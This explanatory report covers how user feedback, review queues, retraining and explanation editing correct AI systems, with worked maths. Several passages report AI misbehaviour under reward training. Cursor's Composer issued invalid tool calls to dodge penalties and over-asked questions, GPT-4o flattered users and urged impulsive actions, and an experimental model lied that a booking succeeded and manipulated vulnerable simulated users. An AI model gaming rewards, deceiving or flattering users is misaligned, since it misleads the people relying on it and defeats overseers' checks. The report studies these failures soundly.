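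The researchers estimate that a correction session takes 13 to 20 minutes, assuming one photo a minute, compared with weeks to months to escalate a problem, retrain the model and revalidate it in a regulated factory. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the session estimate excludes computing time and a regulated factory might have to revalidate an edited bank too. The test also involved no engineers. Instead, a program supplied the correct label from the dataset every time and presented only photos that the detector had got wrong. On a real production line, an inspector would also have to review correct alarms, and would get no alarm for missed defects.

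Real inspectors make mistakes, and one wrong label could do a lot of damage. Marking a defective item as normal can add up to 784 patches to the bank. That is about 6.5% of a bank at the researchers' 12,000-entry limit, but about ten times the 78 entries in a bank built from ten photos. Removing the bad patches later may not fully repair the bank, because the program may have rejected good patches that resembled them, and it discards entries at random when the bank is full. The safest remedy is to restore a copy from before the mistake and repeat the later corrections.

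This method cannot correct some errors. On toothbrushes, deleting entries in response to missed defects did not help. The detector also misses swapped cables, because each patch looks normal and only the arrangement is wrong. The method also needs a detector with an editable store of examples, which most kinds of model lack. A chatbot that consults company documents has a comparable store, since the company can replace an outdated price list and change the next answer that draws on it.

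### When to send an output to a person

A review queue holds an output until a person approves or changes it. Reviewing everything is safe but expensive, so the business customer needs a rule for which outputs to review.

Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *E* the cost of an error that gets through, and *R* the cost of a review. If reviewers catch every error, a review saves *pE* on average, so it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *R*/*E*. If a review costs $1 and an error costs $20, the company should review any output with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

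Reviewers miss some errors, which makes each review less valuable. If they catch 80%, the average saving falls to 0.8*pE* and the threshold rises to 1/(0.8 × 20), or 6.25%. Reviewers may also introduce errors into correct outputs. If they do this to 1% of correct outputs, and each new error also costs $20, the threshold rises to about 7.4%.

Suppose that these costs apply to the retailer's 10,000 monthly emails, 500 of which go to the wrong queue, and that reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see and introduce none. Suppose the sorter also flags 1,000 doubtful emails, which contain 300 of the errors. Reviewing only those emails costs $1,000 and catches 240 errors, which saves $4,800, for a net gain of $3,800 a month. Reviewing all 10,000 costs $10,000 and catches 400 errors, which saves $8,000, for a net loss of $2,000 a month.

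The threshold depends on the cost of a mistake as well as its probability. For an email about a large order, where a missed cancellation might cost $200, the threshold falls to 0.625%. The retailer might reasonably review all such emails, even when the sorter's confidence seems high.

All this assumes that the sorter's stated confidence is realistic. If it reports a 3% chance of error on emails that it gets wrong 10% of the time, emails that should be reviewed will skip the queue. The retailer can check by comparing the stated chance of error with the actual error rate on emails that staff have sorted by hand. This check should include a random sample of emails that didn't qualify for review, or the retailer will rarely find mistakes the sorter made with high confidence.

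Choosing which cases to review matters less when reviewers will eventually see all the errors. Abbas and colleagues compared reviewing photos in random order with starting from those closest to the detector's threshold, and found no significant difference in the final results. The retailer can't afford to review every email, so its choice of emails matters a lot.

A reviewer's decision changes only the case under review unless the company reuses it. It can serve as a reference example or as a label for the next round of training. But a review queue holds mostly difficult cases, so a model trained only on those would learn from an unrepresentative sample of email.

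### Retraining

Retraining changes the model's weights, so it can improve how the model handles cases that no written instruction or stored example covers. It is slow because the provider has to train, test and release a new version, often after waiting for more data.

Corrections made through retraining are also the hardest to undo individually, because the influence of each one spreads across many weights and the provider can't simply delete it. The provider can return to the previous version, but that also removes the new version's improvements. Otherwise, it has to remove the bad examples from the training data and train again.

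Some business customers can train their own version of a model. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* treat the material that a customer supplies for fine-tuning as the customer's content. OpenAI promises business customers that only they can use their custom models. This protects a company's data, but it also keeps other customers from benefiting from the improvements. If another retailer has the same trouble with the word "invoice", it will have to find and fix the problem itself.

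### What a business user's thumbs-down can change

By default, the main providers don't train their general models on business customers' data. They differ in how they treat feedback, and a user may give feedback without realising that it can change what their company has agreed to share.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when a user of a commercial product clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may use it to train its models. Anthropic first separates the feedback from the user's and customer's IDs. It excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but not text copied from them into the chat. A clerk who clicks thumbs-down because of one sentence could therefore send Anthropic a long conversation containing customers' details. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can prevent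 this by turning off the feedback buttons for all members. A customer that wants to share more can join Anthropic's Development Partner Program, which allows the company to train on everything the customer submits.

OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products unless the organisation explicitly opts in. Companies that use its models through the API, the interface for software developers, can opt in for instance by giving feedback in the Playground. When someone with an individual account gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. An employee who rates a work conversation in a personal account can therefore release company information that a business account would have kept out of training by default.

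Microsoft may use feedback to improve its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, but not to train the underlying language models. Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down at first sends only the vote. Microsoft collects the rest of the feedback when the user presses "Submit". The employer's IT administrator decides whether the form can ask for samples of the content, and can also turn feedback off. The consumer version of Copilot has different rules. Microsoft said in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that its models could learn from users' combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

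Google makes a similar promise about Workspace, its office software. According to Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, the company needs permission to use Workspace data to train the models behind Gemini, Search and other systems outside Workspace.

Many votes never reach the company that trained the model. If the retailer's sorter comes from a small software firm that rents a language model, the clerk's thumbs-down goes to that firm. The firm can change its own instructions or examples, but may have no right to pass the email on. Anthropic also sells access to its models through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Under its terms, it generally can't see customers' inputs or outputs there, except for certain models whose use it may review for safety.

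A business user's thumbs-down does not change the current answer and probably will not affect the next one. At Anthropic, it may contribute to the training of a later model, along with feedback from many other people. At Microsoft, it may lead to a change in the software around the model. OpenAI's default terms exclude business conversations from training. None of these providers promises to fix the specific error a user reports.

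The user's employer can often act sooner. A supervisor who learns that five clerks have complained about cancellations can reword the standing instruction that afternoon. Saved instructions and examples also let a company follow Microsoft's advice that users should know the system will learn from their corrections, without sending anything to a provider for training. A company that turns off the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to protect its data should give staff another place to report errors, such as a shared inbox, and name someone to read it.

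## Training models on users' reactions

A provider can train a model on millions of user reactions, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without anyone reading them, though a single reaction is unlikely to change the model. During training, software converts each reaction into a reward signal, a number that rates the output, and adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. Users don't need to know why the model produced an output, and they don't say why they liked or disliked it.

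The most detailed public accounts of this training come from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, and OpenAI, each describing its own products. OpenAI has explained what led to its excessively flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025.

### Cursor's code suggestions

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor in the code editor Cursor, a model called Cursor Tab predicts what they will do next. The editor may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

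Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so Cursor wanted fewer of them. A better model would only partly help, because it is sometimes impossible to tell from the code written so far what the programmer intends. In those cases the editor should show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had used a separate filter to block suggestions that were unlikely to be accepted. Parth Thakkar, an outside programmer, found in 2022 that the filter combined 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead chose to change the model that makes the suggestions.

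A high acceptance rate would be a poor goal on its own, since a model that made one obvious suggestion a day might reach 100%. Jackson and colleagues therefore describe a reward for each decision. In their simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer has a probability *p* of accepting, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so showing it is better than showing nothing only when *p* is above 25%. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance.

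The company can move the threshold by changing the two rewards. With 0.6 and −0.4, for example, a suggestion would need a 40% chance of being accepted. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to another part of the code and suggesting more. Cognition, the company behind the Windsurf code editor, has described a similar step, turning a measure of all its users' behaviour into a score for each output.

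Cursor didn't need to understand the model's internals to do this. Jackson and colleagues presume that the model forms some internal estimate of the chance of acceptance, but they rely on training to produce it.

### From a reaction to new weights

The training method is a policy gradient. The "policy" is the model's set of probabilities for the actions it could take, including showing nothing. Training repeats four steps:

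1. The model picks an action at random, according to its current probabilities.
2. The programmer accepts or rejects any suggestion, and the software assigns the reward.
3. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of that action.
4. It moves the weights to make the action more likely if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative. A larger reward produces a larger move.

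The mathematical basis is the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

Here θ stands for the weights and J(θ) for the average reward the model earns with them. The situation *s* is the state of the programmer's code, *a* is the action, and R(s, a) is the reward. π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action in that situation. ∇ means the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change, and E means the average over the situations and actions that occur while the model runs. The left side is the direction that would raise the average reward. Cursor can't observe that direction directly, but it can estimate the right side from its record of suggestions and reactions.

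Suppose a toy model has one weight, θ, and one possible suggestion, which it shows with probability *q* = 1/(1 + e^−θ). When θ is 0, it shows the suggestion half the time. The term ∇ log π is then 0.5 when the model shows the suggestion and −0.5 when it doesn't. An acceptance contributes 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, a rejection contributes −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125, and showing no suggestion contributes nothing. If programmers accept 40% of the suggestions they see, acceptances make up 20% of all occasions and rejections 30%, so the average is 0.2 × 0.375 − 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.0375. This is positive, so training raises θ and the suggestion appears more often. If programmers accept only 10%, the average is −0.0375 and the suggestion appears less often.

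The update computed from a single reaction is much larger than the average update, and many of these updates move the model in the wrong direction, so the method needs many reactions. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, though it shows a suggestion for only some of them.

The average in the formula is taken over the current model's actions, so reactions to an older version soon become misleading. If the toy model now shows its suggestion 80% of the time, a record from when it did so half the time has the wrong proportions. A real model's old record also lacks reactions to suggestions that only the new version would make. Statisticians can reweight old data, but the estimates get less reliable as the two versions diverge. Cursor releases each new version to users and collects fresh reactions before the next training step, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson and colleagues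 wrote. They note that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid workers' judgements and release a new model every few months.

Even with frequent releases, the simplified reward gives the model no information about suggestions it withholds, because withholding one always earns zero. If the model becomes almost certain to withhold a good suggestion, programmers rarely get the chance to accept it, and training may take a long time to recover.

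Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit came from fewer interruptions. Cursor doesn't give the acceptance rate itself, but if it was previously 25%, programmers would have gone from accepting 250 of every 1,000 suggestions to accepting about 253 of 790, and rejections would have fallen from 750 to 537. The result doesn't show whether the accepted code was any better.

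A programmer who rejects a suggestion because it contains a bug produces the same reward of −0.25 as one who merely changed their mind. Cursor makes up for the missing reasons by using a large number of reactions. This works for errors that thousands of programmers run into, but one team's unusual problem may have no noticeable effect on the model's weights.

### How Cursor's agent avoided penalties

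Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Most of Composer's reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding environments. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer trains with the same tools it has in the product, on problems that closely match real ones. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Cursor, March 2026) that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent.

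Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from real users' sessions with the current version of its model and converts the users' responses into rewards for training. It then updates the model's weights, tests whether the new version has become worse, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. The agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains, and Cursor reports neither the number of users nor the margin of error. An edit's survival is a better measure than its initial acceptance because the programmer has had more time to find a fault.

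Training on these rewards also produced two unwanted habits. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read files or run programs. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded example earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

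The second habit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer was not penalized for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. An agent should check an ambiguous request before changing someone's code, but nothing in the reward discouraged excessive questions, and the share of responses that included edits fell steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

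Both habits came from options that carried no penalty. Cursor Tab also has such an option, since making no suggestion earns a reward of zero, but the designers wanted the model to use it, whereas they created the one in Composer by accident.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes this kind of gaming riskier but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work notice the cheating, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This argument is persuasive for broken tool calls and endless questions, which leave the work undone, but much less so for wrong output that pleases the user, because nobody will report it.

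Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit, but an agent that works alone for several hours will get fewer responses. Jackson and colleagues expect those responses to be clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result. However, a single reward for a long task gives little indication of which step went wrong. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it described this as a growing problem and introduced training with targeted feedback in words, which gives the model a reason for its error.

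### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users quickly complained that it flattered them. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement where the user needs a correction.

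Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

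An extra signal can do this without changing the first one. Suppose training scores a candid and a flattering answer to the same question, and the total reward is a weighted average of two signals. The numbers here are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total with thumbs at 20% | Total with thumbs at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
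| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once users' thumbs ratings have more than a third of the weight. At 30%, the candid answer still scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69, but another small change could reverse the order. That would fit OpenAI's account that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected the ratings for years, seemed not to have used them this way before. But in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described such ratings as part of how it taught its models, so the new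 element may have been a separate reward based on the ratings.

### Why the tests missed the flattery

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release. The updated model did well on offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests focused on malicious users, who did not cause this problem.

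The A/B test compared versions by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It therefore measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, which was whether users liked the answers. A model trained to earn approval should do well on such a test even if it has other faults. Four employees told the Times that users in the test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

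Only the fourth check, in which experienced staff tried the model themselves, turned up a warning sign. OpenAI says some testers felt the model was "slightly off", but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. According to both accounts, managers released the update because users in the test liked it.

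OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

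The rollback did not fully fix the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

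### OpenAI's later changes

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's responses in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as part of the reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on an offline test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These improvements are large by OpenAI's own measure, but they may be overstated if the reward and the tests relied on similar scoring. Training might not reduce flattery that the scoring misses, and the tests wouldn't count it.

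The commercial incentive to please users remained. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared more about whether people did what they came to do than about how long they stayed. It also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. But the April update had scored well on daily returns, so OpenAI could not have detected the flattery from that measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

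Some users had persuaded OpenAI to keep GPT-4o once, and they protested again when it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. About 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at 100,000 people. OpenAI was still working on sycophancy that spring. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes one of the company's research leads listing sycophancy among the improvements in a new version.

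A reward meant for one personality can also change a model's behaviour outside it. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the personality.

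Users' ratings did not cause the model's references to goblins, but the effects of training on ratings could spread in the same way. Rewarding a model for pleasing people who want encouragement could change its answers to people who want a contract checked. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward by comparing training outputs with and without the creature words, then removed that reward. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so its coding product needed an extra instruction to suppress the words.

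### How strongly people prefer agreement

Asking people which answers they like does not inevitably produce flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large collections of people's choices between chatbot answers. An AI grader rated how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In all three collections, the two answers most often tied on agreement. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third.

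People often preferred agreement where it was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. The worst exception came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on anonymous models' answers. There, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Among the paid annotators of Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points. Users of a commercial chatbot probably resemble the Chatbot Arena voters more closely, because both judge answers to their own questions.

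Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that giving models a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Removing user ratings from training may therefore not stop an assistant from agreeing too readily with people it has information about.

Training models to adopt a manner that users like may also make them less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to be warmer had error rates about 7.6 percentage points higher on ordinary questions and 11 points higher when the user's message included a false belief.

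Users often approve of a harmful conversation unless they recognise the harm. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used software to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude, looking for conversations that might distort someone's beliefs, or in which someone handed a personal judgement or decision to the chatbot. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief also got above-average ratings. But ratings were far below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, and many of those users expressed regret.

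The ratings cover whole conversations and come only from people who chose to vote, so they don't establish that users were approving of the worrying part. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would favour and can supply rewards in training. Anthropic had trained this one to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. On 360 prompts designed to provoke problematic responses, choosing the answers it rated highest did not substantially increase or reduce them. Other training goals can apparently offset some of the effect of training for user approval, though they did not correct the problem here.

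### When approval and correctness diverge

An acceptance or a thumbs-up measures the user's approval at the moment of use. It is a good guide to correctness when the user can judge the output immediately, as a clerk can when an email arrives in the wrong queue, but a poor one when the error is hidden or takes time to appear.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, created an extreme case of an error hidden from users. They repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the model badly for mentioning it. After training, the model often said that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes it tried to talk the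 user out of the trip.

In a separate set of simulated therapy conversations, the researchers made only 2% of users easy to manipulate. The model picked up cues in these users' background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, but behaved properly with nearly everyone else. An average score could easily hide this behaviour, and standard sycophancy tests often showed no deterioration. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations before training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiment shows that this training can produce harmful behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in commercial products, because the researchers designed the users to reward bad behaviour.

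Approval can rise for the wrong reason even without such a dramatic failure. Suppose an assistant drafts replies for the retailer's clerks, and 80% of its drafts are correct. If clerks accept 90% of the correct drafts and 30% of the wrong ones, they accept 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% overall. The provider could raise this to 81% either by making 85% of the drafts correct or by making the wrong drafts more convincing, so that clerks accept 45% of them. A reward based on acceptance would be the same for both changes, but the share of all drafts that are wrong and go out to customers would be 4.5% in the first case and 9% in the second.

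Providers can reduce the difference by rewarding something closer to the eventual result. Cursor measures whether edits stay in the code, and the part of GPT-5 that chooses which model answers was trained partly on measured correctness as well as users' preferences. The retailer could count the replies that lead to a second complaint, though the figures might take weeks and some customers would never complain.

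A faster check is to have someone who knows the refund rules read a random sample of accepted drafts. In a sample of 400, the reviewer would probably find about 22 wrong drafts after the first change and 44 after the second.

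## Correcting a model by editing its explanation

If users could see the reasons behind a model's prediction and change the wrong one, a single edit might improve the model as much as many thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. This is the strongest argument for using explanations to correct models. Researchers have built systems that allow such edits since at least 2009, mostly with models much simpler than those behind chatbots.

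### Explanatory debugging

In 2010 Kulesza and colleagues proposed explanatory debugging, in which a program shows how it reached a decision and the user points out where the reasoning went wrong. Before designing AutoCoder, their prototype for labelling interview transcripts, they gave nine students printed transcripts with labels that supposedly came from a computer. A researcher had written the labels, and the team had then randomly changed 30% of them. The students corrected the labels and explained how the computer should have reasoned.

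Besides single words, their explanations included phrases such as "why does", relationships between words or passages (44 times) and the process of elimination (34 times). AutoCoder therefore let users highlight a combination of words, even across neighbouring passages, and gave that combination a high weight in the model. Users could also delete any rule that looked wrong. The researchers did not have time to add support for the process of elimination.

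Almost all the students had thought the computer looked for single keywords, but after they saw explanations of the labels, seven of the nine thought it also used relationships. However, they tended to treat probabilities as fixed rules. Someone who reads "often" as "always" may see an exception and conclude that the program has ignored a correction.

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) tested a later prototype, EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders. For each message, it shows the words that influenced the choice, with more influential words in larger type, and a chart of how many messages each folder contains. Another panel lists every word the model uses, with bars that users can drag to change the word's importance to each folder. Users can also add or remove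 words, or put a message in the right folder. After each change, arrows show what has risen or fallen, and a grey background marks messages that have switched folders. An undo button reverses any number of edits to the word list.

### How changing a word's importance changes a prediction

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. Its score for a folder *c* is:

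Pr(c) × Pr(w₁ | c)^f₁ × Pr(w₂ | c)^f₂ × …

Pr(c) is the share of the training messages that are in the folder. Pr(w | c) is the probability of the word *w* in that folder, and *f* is the number of times the word appears in the new message. The message goes to the folder with the higher score. The classifier estimates each word's probability from the training messages:

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (sum of all p + sum of all F)

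*F* is the number of times the word appears in the folder's training messages. *p* is a number of imaginary extra appearances, usually 1, added so that a word new to the folder doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. The sums cover all the words the model uses. When a user drags a word's bar upwards, EluciDebug increases *p*.

Suppose the retailer's email sorter worked this way, with ten words and two folders of equal size. Together, the ten words appear 90 times in each folder's training emails, and one imaginary appearance per word brings each folder's total to 100. A customer asks to cancel an order and quotes the order confirmation, so the email contains "cancel" and "invoice" once each. The clerk raises the imaginary appearances of "cancel" in the cancellations folder from 1 to 21.

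| | Billing | Cancellations before the edit | Cancellations after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "invoice" | (1 + 29) / 100 = 30% | (1 + 9) / 100 = 10% | (1 + 9) / 120 = 8.3% |
| "cancel" | (1 + 4) / 100 = 5% | (1 + 9) / 100 = 10% | (21 + 9) / 120 = 25% |
| Product | 0.0150 | 0.0100 | 0.0208 |

Before the edit, the sorter gives billing a probability of 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.010), or 60%. Afterwards, it gives cancellations a probability of 58%, so the email goes to the right queue. The edit also affects every other email that contains "cancel". An email that queries an invoice and mentions cancelling a direct debit will now go to the wrong queue.

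The sorter's prediction also depends on how many training emails each folder has. If billing had twice as many and the word probabilities stayed the same, the edited sorter would give billing a probability of 59% and send the cancellation back there. A clerk who looked only at the words would not understand why the edit had failed.

In a simpler design, the clerk's edit would also have less effect as new training emails arrived, because 20 imaginary appearances make little difference when there are thousands of real ones. EluciDebug prevents this by increasing *p* in proportion to the real count.

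### The EluciDebug experiment

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls that only let them put messages in folders. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible at separating hockey messages from baseball messages. The program started with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones.

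Participants in the EluciDebug group added an average of 34.5 words, removed 8.2, adjusted importance 18.3 times and labelled 47 messages. Those in the other group labelled an average of 182 messages. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. It combines the share of messages assigned to a topic that belong there with the share of the topic's messages that the model finds. The average final score was 0.85 in the EluciDebug group and 0.77 in the other group. Each action improved the score by an average of 0.34 percentage points in the EluciDebug group, compared with 0.16 in the other, which is the basis for the claim that corrections were up to twice as efficient.

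The efficiency figure is based on the number of actions, not the time they took. The EluciDebug group performed about 108 actions in half an hour, or one every 17 seconds, while the other group labelled a message every 10 seconds.

The result also depended on limiting how many words the models used. To keep the word list readable, EluciDebug's model started with only ten words, and the version without word controls always used the ten most informative. When the researchers retrained everyone's models on all the words in the labelled messages, the models from people who had only labelled messages scored 0.94, against 0.87 for the EluciDebug group. The label-only group had provided almost four times as many labels in the same half hour. When the groups were compared at equal numbers of actions, the label-only group never did better than the EluciDebug group.

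For the retailer, this comparison favours learning from labels, because clerks already move misfiled emails as part of their work. Editing words would be more useful on the first day of a new queue, when there are few emails to learn from.

The EluciDebug group also scored 52% higher on a test of understanding, averaging 15.8 points out of 24 compared with 10.4. Participants read 12 short messages and said how the program would classify each one and why. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to the topic, where the averages were 6.8 and 2.8 out of 8. However, only the EluciDebug group could see a list of important words during the test, so the result shows that people could use the explanation, but not how much they had learned from it. Few people in either group understood the effect of folder size, where the averages were 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8.

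### Training a model to ignore the wrong evidence

Neural networks have too many weights for a user to adjust with bars. Explanatory interactive learning instead uses people's corrections to retrain the network. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes the general method. The program selects some examples and shows the user a prediction for each, with an explanation such as a heatmap. The user corrects the prediction, the explanation or both, and the program retrains the model. This repeats until the model is good enough or the time runs out.

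Correcting the explanation can help even when the prediction is right. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a model for prioritising pneumonia patients that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. In the hospital records, patients with asthma had done better because they had received better care. More records from the same hospital would have reinforced the mistake, but a doctor who saw the model's reasons could have spotted it.

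The program can turn a correction into new training examples. In the method that *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) introduced, the user marks what the model should have ignored, and the program creates copies of the example in which that part varies but the correct answer stays the same. Ross and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training objective, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

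L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here *n* runs over the training examples, *k* over the possible answers, *d* over the input features (such as the pixels of an image) and *i* over the model's weights θᵢ. yₙₖ is 1 if *k* is the correct answer for example *n* and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives that answer. x_nd is the value of feature *d* in example *n*, and A_nd is 1 if a person has marked that feature as irrelevant in that example and 0 otherwise. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

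The first part of the formula is small when the model gives the correct answers high probabilities. The middle part contains the user's corrections. In it, ∂/∂x_nd is the rate at which the model's log probabilities change when the feature changes slightly, so a large value means the model is sensitive to that feature. Squaring it penalises sensitivity in either direction, and multiplying by A_nd limits the penalty to features a user has marked. The last part discourages large weights.

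For example, suppose someone has marked a pixel as irrelevant, its rate is 0.02, and λ₁ is 1,000, the value Ross and colleagues used in most of their tests. The pixel adds 1,000 × 0.02², or 0.4, to the objective. Giving the correct answer a probability of 67% adds about the same amount, since −log 0.67 is about 0.4. An unmarked pixel with the same rate adds nothing.

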